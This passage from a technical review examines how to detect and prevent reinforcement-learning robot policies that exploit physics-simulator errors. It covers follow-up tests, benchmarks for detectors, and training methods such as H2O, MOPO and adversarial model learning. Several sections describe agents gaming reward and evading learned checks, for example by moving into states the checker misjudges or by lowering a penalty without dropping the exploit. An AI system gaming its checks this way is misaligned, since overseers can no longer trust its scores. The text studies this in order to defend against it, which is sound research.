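Simplifying the simulation also limits what the check can compare. A simulation that moves the whole body once per second can be compared with a real robot only on those whole-body movements, not joint by joint. This may be enough for navigation, and the reference model would need only a little data on how accurately the real robot follows its commands. Truong and colleagues already suggest collecting such data to add realistic movement errors to the simple simulation. The approach doesn't extend to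 grasping, throwing or jumping, where the policy has to control the contact forces itself.

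## Following up a flag and testing the detector

A flag doesn't show whether the policy's score depends on a physics error, so engineers have to follow it up. They can start with tests that need only a computer and move on to the real robot if doubt remains. The costs in the table are rough estimates.

| Test | Cost | A bad result suggests | A good result suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller time step | Minutes of computing | The score depends on integration errors or missed contacts | Any error doesn't depend on the time step |
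| Energy and overlap audit | Hours of analysis | An error at a known step, which engineers can correct before a rerun | No free energy and no overlapping solids |
| Varied friction and noise | Hundreds of simulated runs | The behaviour needs particular values, realistic or not | The behaviour tolerates those changes |
| Second physics engine | Days of rebuilding the task | The behaviour depends on the first engine or on details of the task's set-up | An error specific to one engine is unlikely |
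| Real robot | Days to months, and possible damage | The behaviour doesn't transfer, for whatever reason | The behaviour works on that robot |

### Smaller time steps and an energy audit

For the first test, the policy should still choose actions at its usual rate. Otherwise the test changes the controller as well as the physics.

One rerun with a different time step is weak evidence, because contact magnifies small differences and can change the outcome even when the policy isn't exploiting the simulator. If a policy succeeds in 90% of its runs without an exploit, it would fail about twice in a set of 20 reruns. It would fail ten or more times less than once in 100,000 such sets.

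A smaller time step reduces the energy a body gains from a missed contact, but it doesn't correct a wrong friction coefficient. It can also make a false contact worse, because PhysX removes an overlap within one step. If the step is a quarter as long, PhysX has to push the object out four times as fast, unless that exceeds the speed limit the user has set.

The rerun can also log every physics step, including motor torques and contact forces, which the original run may not have done. Engineers can then compare the change in total energy E at each step with the work W that the motors did:

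unexplained energy = ΔE − W

If E includes the energy stored in springs and nothing outside pushes the robot, this number should never be clearly above zero, because friction and damping only remove energy. The audit also lists solid bodies that overlap by more than the engine normally allows.

Some exploits pass this audit. For example, a two-finger pinch that relies on too much friction creates no energy or overlap. The audit also finds errors that don't affect the score, like the objects that start inside LIBERO's tables. Engineers therefore have to correct the error and score the policy again, as Zhou and colleagues did.

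### Varying friction and noise

To make their puck-pushing policy robust, Peng and colleagues randomised 95 parameters during training, including the mass of each link of the arm, the damping of each joint, the friction of the puck and the height of the table. Engineers could vary similar parameters in a follow-up test. For example, a grasp that needs a friction coefficient of 1 would fail if they lowered the coefficient to a realistic value.

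A skill that works on a real robot but is fragile also fails this test. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes a six-legged robot that finds a new way to walk after damage. According to the team's *Press material for "Robots that can adapt like animals" (Nature cover)*, a gait that they had tested many times on the real robot didn't work at all after the university waxed the floor. That gait would probably also fail in a simulation with a slippery floor, although it doesn't exploit errors in the simulator's physics.

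*Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) offers a way to tell fragile skills from exploits. Jakobi separates the parts of a simulation that model something real from those that are there only because the program needs some value. One simulation of a T-shaped maze, for example, modelled the walls as an endless corridor, so its sensor readings at the junction were arbitrary. Jakobi varied such arbitrary parts widely from trial to trial, so that controllers couldn't score reliably by using them, and varied the realistic parts only enough to cover their likely errors. Controllers that still scored reliably also worked on the real robots. With too much variation, no reliable controller evolves.

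Engineers can apply the same distinction to a finished policy. Friction, mass and motor strength are physical properties, so they should vary only within their measured uncertainty. The physics time step, the number of solver iterations and the order in which the engine handles contacts exist only in the simulator. If the score collapses when only these settings change, the policy depends on the engine. The settings must stay in the range where the engine is stable, or every policy will fail. Peng and colleagues list the time between actions among their parameters but no solver settings, so a policy could tolerate all those variations and still use a collision bug.

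Simulating too little noise or too much can be misleading. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey evolved controllers for the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 6 cm across. They simulated it with no noise, with the noise they had measured on the real robot, and with twice that much. For each noise level and task, they evolved five controllers and judged by eye how closely the real behaviour matched the simulated behaviour.

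| Average match, out of 10 | No noise | Measured noise | Double noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | 6.2 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Driving towards a light | 5.6 | 7.8 | 5.4 |

These are subjective scores for a few controllers, but individual cases show what went wrong. One controller, evolved without noise, circled the simulated arena by turning exactly 90° each time. The real robot's turns were never exact, and it hit obstacles. Adding noise to the simulation would have exposed the controller's reliance on exact turns.

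Another controller, evolved with double noise, relied on that noise. When the controller faced the lamp, its two sensors received too little light to drive it forward, and only random peaks in the readings kept it moving. The real robot jittered from side to side and sometimes backed away from the lamp. Only a test with less noise would have exposed this reliance, so the follow-up should test the policy with both more and less noise than it had in training.

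### A second physics engine

Rerunning a policy in another physics engine tests many approximations at once, but ordinary policies often fail this test. In *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) trained policies on five standard tasks and ran them in other versions of the same tasks. They used 100 random seeds for each combination of task and training algorithm. The table shows average scores for two tasks in which a moving cart balances one or two poles.

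| Task and algorithm | Trained in | Score in the same engine | Score in the other engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pole, SAC | MuJoCo | 199 | 130 (Bullet) |
| One pole, SAC | Bullet | 153 | 2.4 (MuJoCo) |
| Two poles, PPO | MuJoCo | 1,709 | 1,141 (Bullet) |
| Two poles, PPO | Bullet | 1,855 | 95 (MuJoCo) |

Policies trained in MuJoCo kept about two thirds of their score, while those trained in Bullet lost nearly all of it. Balancing a pole involves hardly any contact, so a policy has little to exploit, and most of these failures probably have other causes. Results also varied with the random seed. In a simpler pole-balancing task, most policies trained in the engine ODE reached the maximum score of 200 in OpenAI Gym's version, but the others scored low enough to bring the average down to 118.

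Some failures come from how a task was rebuilt. In Bullet's version of Ant, the four-legged robot, most of the state variables are dummies. According to Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, this explains why policies trained in Bullet did badly in MuJoCo, where all the variables carry information.

Success in a second engine can therefore be more informative than failure. Suppose that half of the flagged policies exploit an error, and that 95% of those fail in the second engine, compared with 60% of the others. A failure then raises the probability of an exploit only from 50% to 61%, while a success lowers it to 11%.

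Success in a second engine is much weaker evidence against an exploit if both engines share the error. Habitat and iGibson both use Bullet, so moving a policy between them doesn't test Bullet's contact code. Independent engines can also share an approximation. Drake and MuJoCo both apply contact forces at single points, which is probably why both made Cassie's body twist too sharply on landing. A policy that benefited from that twist could succeed in both.

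### Trials on the real robot

Hardware trials are short, but organising them takes time. Each trial with Cully and colleagues' six-legged robot took about eight seconds, and an experiment typically needed eight or fewer trials, so their 240 experiments with the robot add up to only a few hours of trials. Yet running these and another 210 experiments with a robot arm took months.

Engineers can replay the recorded actions on the robot or let the policy control it. A replay tests the flagged motion, but it can't correct for small differences, so a walking robot may fall within seconds even if its gait is sound. It is safer to start the replay just before the flagged step and compare only the next fraction of a second. The policy can correct for small differences, but it may never bring the robot into the flagged situation.

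An apparent failure can also be a measurement error. The six-legged robot used a camera on its back to estimate how far it had travelled. When the robot flipped over, the estimate could be wrong by several metres in either direction. The team therefore counted any estimate below zero or above two metres as zero, so a gait that worked upside down could have scored zero.

A successful test on a real robot shows only that the behaviour works on that robot under those conditions. Lehman and colleagues describe a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved on a real chip to tell two signals apart. It worked only at the laboratory's temperature and relied on peculiarities of that chip. Engineers should also compare the real score with the simulated one, because a policy can lose the benefit of an exploit outside the simulator and still succeed, as the Habitat agents did.

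### Surprising behaviours that broke no physical law

The upside-down gait was a real candidate. Cully and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites, which looks for the best example of every type of behaviour instead of a single best one. They defined each type by how often each of the six feet touched the ground. With five levels per foot, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 possible types, and the algorithm found gaits for about 13,000.

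The team assumed that no gait could keep all six feet off the ground. In the simulator, the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. This gait doesn't require a physics error, because an elbow can push against the floor just as a foot can. A reference model fitted to upright walking would still predict it badly, so a checker that measures coverage should label it "outside the data". Neither Lehman and colleagues nor the press material reports a test of this gait on the real robot.

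In 1996 David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen evolved neural networks to move a simulated robot arm, OSCAR-6, to a target in mid-air. After they modified the simulator, evolution took five times as long. They discovered that the arm's main motor no longer worked, so the arm couldn't turn directly towards distant targets. Instead, the arm slowly turned its elbow away from the target and then whipped it back, and inertia turned the whole arm. The arm repeated this until it reached the target.

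Whether a real arm could do this depends on friction. If the base turned without friction and only the elbow moved, the base would end up where it started, because the arm's total angular momentum would stay at zero. With dry friction, a slow movement can leave the base in place while a fast one shifts it. A stiffer base might not move at all. Lehman and colleagues report no hardware test of this behaviour either.

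Rerunning this case with the bug repaired could also give a misleading result. The networks evolved while their commands to the main motor had no effect, and after the repair those commands would move the arm. The score might therefore drop sharply even though the whipping motion breaks no physical law. A fairer test would use a real arm with its main motor switched off.

In the third case, an arm moved a small box around a table. Researchers disabled its gripper so it could neither open nor close, and expected the arm to push the box clumsily. MAP-Elites found a fast sweep that struck the box in a way that forced the fingers open, and the fingers then held the box firmly. This is plausible if the fingers give way under force, but a locked gripper would stay shut or break. A faulty contact could also push a box between closed fingers, so the behaviour would deserve a full follow-up. Lehman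 and colleagues don't say whether this arm was simulated or real, and they don't report separately confirming the behaviour on hardware.

### Learned checks and hand-written rules

Hand-written rules and a learned check would treat these behaviours differently. The elbow walk, for example, passes a test for energy created from nothing or for overlapping solids, however unusual it looks. The comparison below is based on how each check works, not on measured detection rates.

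| Behaviour | Hand-written rules | Learned check |
|---|---|---|
| Free energy from integration or missed contacts | Catch it if the log includes torques | Catches large gains, or small ones that add up |
| Objects inside or passing through walls | Catch it by comparing shapes | Unreliable |
| Box surfing | Catch it by comparing momentum with outside forces | Catches it only if the model knows what the agent stands on |
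| Grasp with too much friction | Miss it unless someone has measured the friction | Catches it over many steps |
| Jump with motors that are too strong | Miss it unless the rules include the real motors' limits | Catches it if the recordings cover similar movements |
| Wall sliding | Miss it unless a rule makes the robot stop at walls | Catches it if the recordings include collisions |
| Elbow walk (valid) | Accept it | Gives no verdict, or a false alarm if it ignores coverage |

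Rules need no recordings and work in states no real robot has visited. Their main drawback is the time engineers must spend thinking of each error in advance. Thresholds may also need adjusting for each task, because the share of correct flags can vary as widely as it did for Zhou and colleagues' tool.

A learned check needs recordings of the real robot, test runs from perhaps 20 or more different honest policies to set the threshold, and new data when the robot changes. But it can detect motion that this robot can't produce, even if another robot could. General laws of mechanics don't rule out such motion, because they allow a friction coefficient of 1 or a very strong motor.

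Rules and learned checks miss different exploits, which is the main reason to run both. If rules catch 60% of exploits, a learned check catches 50%, and their misses are independent, together they catch 80%. If each wrongly flags 1% of honest policies, together they wrongly flag at most 2%. Engineers can start with the policies that both checks flag.

### Designing a test of the detector

To measure such rates, engineers need policies that they already know do or do not exploit a bug. They can get these by deliberately adding bugs to a simulator that can be switched on and off. One bug might turn off collisions with a wall, another might double the friction, and a third might use the Euler method that gave Sims's swimmers free energy. Running a policy with the bug on and off shows how much of its score depends on the bug. A policy that scores 100 with the bug and 40 without it exploits the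 bug, while one that drops from 100 to 98 hardly depends on it.

The reference model should learn from a real robot or, failing that, from a different physics engine with different masses and friction. If it learned from the same simulator with the bug switched off, the test would lack the ordinary reality gap and be too easy.

Next, engineers train agents with the bug switched on, using many random seeds because some agents won't find it. They train the honest policies with the bug switched off. Even these policies can benefit from the bug by accident when it is on, as some Habitat agents did from wall sliding, so engineers then switch it on and measure how much the policies depend on it.

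In a test of the detector, policies that don't exploit the simulator should score about as well as those that do. Otherwise, a detector could appear to work by flagging every fast or successful policy. Since exploits often raise the score, matching the two groups may mean using exploiting policies from earlier in training.

The honest group should also include strange behaviours. Running MAP-Elites in the simulator without the planted bug can supply thousands of them, including gaits like the elbow walk. Some of these may exploit simulator errors that nobody planted, so engineers should audit a sample or test it on hardware.

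A detector that catches new examples of a familiar exploit may still miss other types. For example, one tuned on cans that fly out of baskets may recognise another flying can but miss a grasp with too much friction. Engineers should therefore leave out one whole type of exploit while they choose the model, the features and the threshold, then test the detector on that type. They can repeat this for each type in turn.

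Detection rates should also be reported separately for each type of exploit. A detector that catches all 20 flying cans and one of 20 bad grasps has an average detection rate of about 50%, even though it misses nearly all the bad grasps. The false alarm rate should be measured on policies that do the same task without exploits, since a normal jump may leave larger residuals than a normal walk. Small samples leave both rates uncertain. If a detector catches 18 of 20 exploits, a 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate runs from 68% to 99%. If it raises no false alarms on 100 exploit-free policies, the true false alarm rate could be up to 3%.

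OOD-RL-Bench and ODRL each do only part of this. OOD-RL-Bench adds known faults and measures detection, but most of the faults are in sensors or motors, and no policy learns to exploit them. ODRL trains policies in simulators with altered physics and measures their rewards, but it doesn't test whether a detector flags the altered physics.

### Searching for faults on purpose

Engineers can only plant bugs that they can imagine. Reinforcement learning could find others if the agent were rewarded for exposing faults. Interconnects' *Using RL's exploitation to debug*, a newsletter post, proposes something similar for robot controllers. In its main example, a robot moves objects from a pile onto a conveyor belt. A second agent chooses the objects and the speed of the belt, and its reward is the negative of the robot's, so it learns to create situations in which the robot fails. The post reports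 no experiment, though its author later heard from a couple of companies that were already doing this.

That agent looks for weaknesses in the controller, not in the physics engine. To find engine faults, engineers could reward an agent for unexplained energy, deep overlaps, or motion that changes greatly when the time step shrinks. The size of the residual would be a worse reward because the agent could raise it by moving into states where the reference model is wrong, even if the simulator is right.

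Using such searches to test software is an old idea. Lehman and colleagues report that Robert Feldt's aircraft brake, which scored well by causing a numerical overflow, led to early work on finding software bugs through evolution. They also show why one round of repairs may not be enough. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put every atom at the same point. The physicists patched their model to forbid this, and the next search found arrangements that broke a different physical law.

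## Training agents under the check

Engineers who check a policy only after training lose the training run if the policy exploits the simulator. They could instead use the implausibility score during training, so that exploits no longer increase the agent's reward. The agent would then search for weaknesses in both the reference model and the physics engine.

### Reviewing, rejecting and penalising

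When engineers check only finished policies, the agent never learns from the score, so an exploit passes only if the reference model happens to be wrong about it. Engineers who retrain until a policy passes still create some selection pressure for such exploits. If 1% of exploiting policies pass, a team that trains 70 of them has about an even chance of approving at least one.

Rejecting suspicious runs during training helps keep the agent from building on an exploit, but how well this works depends on whether the program discards those runs or scores them as zero. Suppose honest runs score 100 points and exploiting runs score 150, and the check wrongly passes 1% of exploiting runs and wrongly rejects 1% of honest ones. If the program discards rejected runs, the agent learns nothing from 99 of every 100 exploiting runs, but the one that passes still scores 150, so training slowly favours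 the exploit. If rejected runs count as zero, exploiting scores 1.5 points on average and honest behaviour scores 99. Counting them as zero therefore works unless the agent, over millions of runs, finds a variant of the exploit that passes more than 66% of the time.

Engineers can also subtract a penalty from the reward at every step:

r̃ = r − λ·c

Here c is the implausibility score of the transition and λ sets the size of the penalty. Every small reduction in the score now reduces the penalty, so the agent can gradually correct a grasp that relies on slightly too much friction, which a threshold might never catch. This also puts the most optimization pressure on the reference model, because the agent can move step by step toward an exploit that the model scores as plausible, whereas with a threshold it has to find one by chance.

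The agent can lower the penalty by giving up the exploit or by moving to states where the reference model is wrong. For example, DARC's penalty for sliding along a wall can disappear if the real data include no collisions. Because the penalty falls in both cases, a lower penalty doesn't show that training is working. In the robot-arm experiment by Eysenbach and colleagues, the reward in the target environment rose as well, which is much better evidence that the arm had stopped relying on the broken joint.

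### How H2O lowers the value of simulated experience

Niu, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *When to Trust Your Simulator*, introduced a method called H2O that trains on a fixed set of real recordings and on unlimited practice in an inaccurate simulator. The agent learns a value Q(s, a), the return it can expect after taking action a in state s, and its policy favours actions with high values. Training moves each Q(s, a) towards a target:

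target = r + γ·Q(s′, a′)

where a′ is the policy's next action and γ, here 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. If faulty physics produces s′, the target can be too high, and the error spreads backwards to the actions that led there.

To find such transitions, H2O estimates the gap between the two dynamics:

u(s, a) = average over simulated s′ of log[p_sim(s′|s,a) / p_real(s′|s,a)]

This is the average of DARC's −Δr, and H2O estimates it with the same pair of classifiers. Dividing each u by the total for a batch of simulated transitions gives weights ω that add up to one. If δ is the difference between Q(s, a) and its target, H2O minimises

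β·[log Σ ω·exp(Q) − mean of Q on real data] + ½·mean of δ² on real data + ½·mean of (p_real/p_sim)·δ² on simulated data

The bracket lowers the values of simulated actions with large gaps and raises the values of recorded real actions, with β setting the strength. The last term gives less weight to suspicious transitions. If a slide along a wall is 50 times less likely in reality than in the simulator, it counts only 2% as much as a realistic transition when the agent updates its values.

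The push depends on the value as well as the gap. A gap nine times larger has the same effect on the push as a value higher by ln 9 ≈ 2.2. HalfCheetah, the simulated two-legged runner, can earn about 7,000 points in 1,000 steps, which corresponds to values around 700. Values can easily differ by more than 2.2, so the push may apply mostly to the highest values instead of the largest gaps.

Two shortcuts also make H2O's gap estimate too coarse for a detector. The program gets only one simulated next state for each action, so it draws ten random points around that state, spread as widely as the states in the entire real dataset. That spread would obscure most one-step residuals. The program also limits the classifiers' outputs, so a transition can look at most about 55 times as likely in one environment as in the other, and a can flying across the room would score about the same as a moderately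 unlikely movement.

### The HalfCheetah and robot tests

Niu and colleagues treated the ordinary MuJoCo version of HalfCheetah as reality. They made three inaccurate simulators: one with double gravity, one with 0.3 times the friction, and one with random noise added to every joint command. The "real" recordings came from a standard benchmark. The medium set came from a half-trained policy, and the replay set came from that policy's earlier training. The expert set mixed medium and expert runs.

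H2O was compared with DARC, with SAC, a standard algorithm trained only in the inaccurate simulator, and with CQL, which learns only from the recordings. The table gives average returns in the "real" environment over five random seeds.

| Recordings | Simulator error | SAC | CQL | DARC | H2O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Gravity | 4,513 | 6,066 | 5,011 | 7,085 |
| Medium | Friction | 2,684 | 6,066 | 6,113 | 6,848 |
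| Medium | Joint noise | 4,137 | 6,066 | 5,484 | 7,212 |
| Replay | Gravity | 4,513 | 5,774 | 5,105 | 6,813 |
| Replay | Friction | 2,684 | 5,774 | 5,503 | 5,928 |
| Replay | Joint noise | 4,137 | 5,774 | 5,137 | 6,747 |
| Expert | Gravity | 4,513 | 3,748 | 4,759 | 4,707 |
| Expert | Friction | 2,684 | 3,748 | 9,038 | 6,745 |
| Expert | Joint noise | 4,137 | 3,748 | 5,288 | 5,280 |

H2O had the highest average in all six tests with medium and replay data. DARC was far ahead in one of the three tests with expert data and nearly level with H2O in the other two.

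The team also tested H2O with parts removed, using double gravity and replay data. Giving every simulated transition the same weight in the push lowered the return only from 6,813 to 6,675, which is less than the variation between seeds. Removing both the push and the pull lowered it to 6,501. Keeping the push but no longer discounting suspicious transitions lowered it to 4,721. Most of the benefit therefore came from discounting unrealistic transitions rather than penalising them.

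In another experiment, the researchers tested the gap estimate by distorting the simulated joint commands more the faster HalfCheetah ran, so the most rewarding states were also the least realistic. The estimated gap rose with the distortion, but only later in training, so an agent could learn an exploit before the classifiers could detect it.

The hardware test used a robot that balances on two wheels. The team recorded 100,000 transitions of human control, or about eight minutes at 200 Hz, for each of two tasks. The simulator, Isaac Gym, did not reproduce the dead zones in the robot's motors or the sliding friction of its wheels. In the standing task, the H2O policy held the robot steady after 11 seconds, while the robot hit the ground at about 12 seconds under the CQL policy. In the task of driving at 0.2 m/s, the robot stayed close to the target speed under H2O and went nearly twice as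 fast under CQL. Under SAC and DARC, it lost its balance almost immediately in both tasks. The reported rewards come from one recorded episode per method, so they are weak evidence of how reliable each policy is.

Other researchers got weaker results. In *Improving Offline Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Simulators*, Hou, Sun and colleagues (2024) ran H2O with double gravity on 12 datasets from three simulated robots. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100, H2O averaged 33.6, compared with a published average of 59.1 for CQL. H2O beat CQL on the three datasets that contained only random actions and on two others, both from HalfCheetah.

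Hou and colleagues averaged 74.5 with their own method, which gives simulated transitions less weight in states that the real data cover and more weight elsewhere. This weighting would be a poor defence against exploits, because it relies on the simulator most in states with no real data.

None of these experiments shows how H2O handles a physics exploit. Double gravity, low friction and noisy joints probably make running harder, so the agent had little to gain from the simulator's errors. A missed contact that gives free energy is more dangerous because training would reward the agent for exploiting it.

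### What H2O+ changed

In *H2O+*, Niu, Ji and colleagues (2023) criticised H2O for being too conservative. H2O builds on CQL, which deliberately underestimates values, and an agent may have to unlearn these low estimates before it can improve. H2O also has no mechanism to encourage exploration and doesn't work with newer methods for learning from recordings, and its gap estimate takes a lot of computation and is error-prone.

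H2O+ drops the push and the explicit gap estimate. It learns a separate value V(s) from the real recordings alone and mixes it into the target:

target = r + γ·[0.1·V(s′) + 0.9·Q(s′, a′)]

A bonus for varied actions (left out of the formula) encourages exploration. H2O+ still discounts suspicious simulated transitions with the ratio p_real/p_sim.

Across nine simulator errors, H2O+ averaged 6,947 on HalfCheetah with replay data, compared with 6,573 for H2O. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, it averaged 3,596 across seven errors, compared with 2,738 for H2O. In the gravity test, removing V(s) from the target lowered the return only from 6,861 to 6,738. Removing the discounting lowered it to 5,579, so discounting mattered most, as it did in H2O.

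The new robot trials took place on a furry carpet. Each task had only 16,588 recorded transitions, about 90 seconds of driving. H2O+ kept the robot standing for more than 30 seconds and within 0.2 m of its starting point. It was also the only method that drove forward at the target speed. H2O, SAC and DARC fell within three seconds when standing and within four when driving. The small dataset may explain H2O's failure, since Niu and colleagues had warned that H2O could do worse than CQL on HalfCheetah with 40,000 or fewer real transitions.

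### Penalties for uncertainty

To keep the agent out of states where the reference model is unreliable, engineers can also penalise uncertainty. The idea comes from offline reinforcement learning, where the agent practises inside a model learned from recordings, without a physics engine. *MOPO* (2020) replaces the reward with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ·u(s, a)

where u(s, a) now stands for the model's uncertainty. MOReL, another method from 2020, sets a limit instead. If the models in an ensemble disagree too much about a transition, the run moves to a halt state with a low reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, describes both methods as ways to stop an agent from profiting from transitions that the model invents in unknown regions.

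*MOPO* also proves a guarantee. If u is at least as large as the model's true error, and λ has the size that the theory requires, then the trained policy π̂ satisfies

J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2λ·U(π) for every policy π

where J is the real return and U(π) is the total uncertainty that π would meet inside the model. The trained policy is therefore nearly as good as any policy that stays in familiar states. The guarantee says little about how it compares with a better policy that goes somewhere new.

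*Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the true error is unknown because computing it would require the real dynamics. MOPO therefore has to use a substitute. According to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), the original version used only the largest noise estimate that any network in the ensemble gave for its own prediction. This substitute would fail with the released RWM-U model, whose noise estimates were far too small.

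RWM-U uses the disagreement between five output heads instead. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) lists a penalty weight λ of 1.0, with 6 million transitions to train the model and up to a billion imagined steps to train the policy. Singh's audit found that this disagreement ranks errors well but is several times too small. Engineers can correct this by raising λ if the factor is constant. But if all five heads make the same wrong prediction, the penalty is close to zero for any λ, and the agent has many chances to find such a state in a billion steps.

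Choosing λ is difficult even if the penalty works as intended. Suppose a robot can walk normally, use an exploit, or learn a useful new gait that the recordings don't cover:

| Behaviour | Simulated reward | Penalty before multiplying by λ |
|---|---|---|
| Normal walk | 100 | 1 |
| New gait | 120 | 4 |
| Exploit | 150 | 6 |

The exploit earns the most when λ is below 10, and normal walking earns the most above that. The new gait beats normal walking only when λ is below 6.7 and beats the exploit only when λ is above 15, so the agent never chooses it. More real data on the new gait would help by lowering its penalty while the exploit's stayed high.

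*Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) observes that MOPO often fails to reach expert-level performance even when the recordings contain it. Over-cautious training may also explain this failure.

### Training the reference model against the policy

Instead of keeping the agent away from the model's errors, engineers can send an agent to find them. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri look for the model that minimises

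max over π of |J(π, p_real) − J(π, p_ref)|

The worst-case error is the largest error in the model's prediction of any policy's return. Searching for the worst policy directly would take substantial resources, so the method rewards a policy for reaching transitions that the model predicts badly. A critic network estimates the size of each error by comparing real next states with predicted ones. The policy runs in the real environment, the model learns from the new data, and the cycle repeats.

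The paper proves that, for every policy,

|J(π, p_real) − J(π, p_ref)| ≤ γ·L·E

where E is the largest total error that any policy can collect in the real environment, and L limits how steeply the expected return changes from one state to a nearby one. The bound covers exploits that end in impossible states. An exploit has to begin with a transition where model and reality part ways, and the real robot can reach the state just before it.

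Contact is a problem for this guarantee. The paper shows that L is finite if, among other conditions, the model's predictions for two nearby states move apart by no more than about 1% per step when γ is 0.99. A falling block breaks that condition, because a tiny difference in height determines whether it has already bounced. L could still be finite, but it might be so large that the bound is useless.

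A related guarantee depends on how well the data cover the states and actions that policies visit. Its bound multiplies the model's average error by a factor κ, which must be large enough that no policy visits any state-action pair more than κ times as often as the pair appears in the data. If an exploit fills 1% of a policy's steps but only 0.01% of the data, κ is at least 100. If the exploit never appears in the data, no finite κ is large enough, so there is no guarantee.

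Dann, Mansour and Mohri first tested how well the method predicts motion in five simulated tasks, using initial data that included few contacts or other sudden changes. The method reduced errors in these sensitive regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with ordinary training on the same initial data. For the pendulum, the error in sensitive regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081, but the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076. A checker that used this model might catch more exploits near the pendulum's extremes and be less precise elsewhere.

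The team then trained policies entirely inside learned models of four control tasks. Policies trained with the new method came close to the best possible return in the "real" environment on all four. Policies trained in a standard model, which learned from data collected by an ordinary reward-seeking agent, failed on three. The "real" environments were also simulators, and each method took a million steps in them. At 50 steps per second, a physical robot would have to move continuously for about five and a half hours to take that many steps, with much of the movement chosen because its outcome was hard to predict.

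An agent that only looks for errors might waste those steps on the chaotic motion of a robot that has already fallen, so the experiments gave equal weight to the task reward. This weighting could make the agent miss exploits, since an exploit that works only in the simulator earns no task reward in reality.

### Held-out models, real trials and refitting

Engineers can train a second reference model and keep its scores out of training. If the agent's score improves on the training model but not on the held-out one, the agent is probably exploiting the training model. Dann, Mansour and Mohri similarly trained their final policies in a separate model that had no influence on the critic or on data collection. But that model learned from the same data as their other model, so the two could share blind spots. A held-out model needs its own recordings, and preferably a different design. It also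 becomes less independent each time engineers change the training in response to its score.

Real trials of the current policy don't depend on any model being right. The transferability approach used about ten of them to find gaits that worked on a real robot. DARC offers indirect evidence that such trials help. It did well in its original tests, where it kept collecting transitions from the target. When Niu and colleagues gave it only fixed recordings, it did worse than CQL in five of the six tests with medium and replay data. The two studies used different tasks, so this is not a clean comparison.

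An exploit that appears in 30% of trials has a 97% chance of appearing at least once in ten trials. Engineers need to repeat the trials throughout training, because new exploits can appear late, as box surfing did in the hide-and-seek game.

The trials become more useful if engineers add the results to the real data and refit the reference model. Once a robot has driven into a wall and stopped, the next model can learn that the robot doesn't slide. The policy-training experiments by Dann, Mansour and Mohri are the best evidence for this step. The researchers fitted the final simulators by the usual method of maximising the probability of the data, so the advantage came mainly from collecting data where the model had been wrong.

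New data can also receive too much weight. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the error in sensitive regions was 0.140 with ordinary training. Capping the weight of each new example at three times that of an ordinary one reduced the error to 0.077. A cap of ten times reduced it only to 0.119, and the results varied more between seeds.

Singh's audit found that refitting can also make a model less useful even as its accuracy improves. After each refit, engineers should therefore test the model with a policy whose real behaviour they know, set the threshold again with honest policies, and rescore the policies that passed under the old model.
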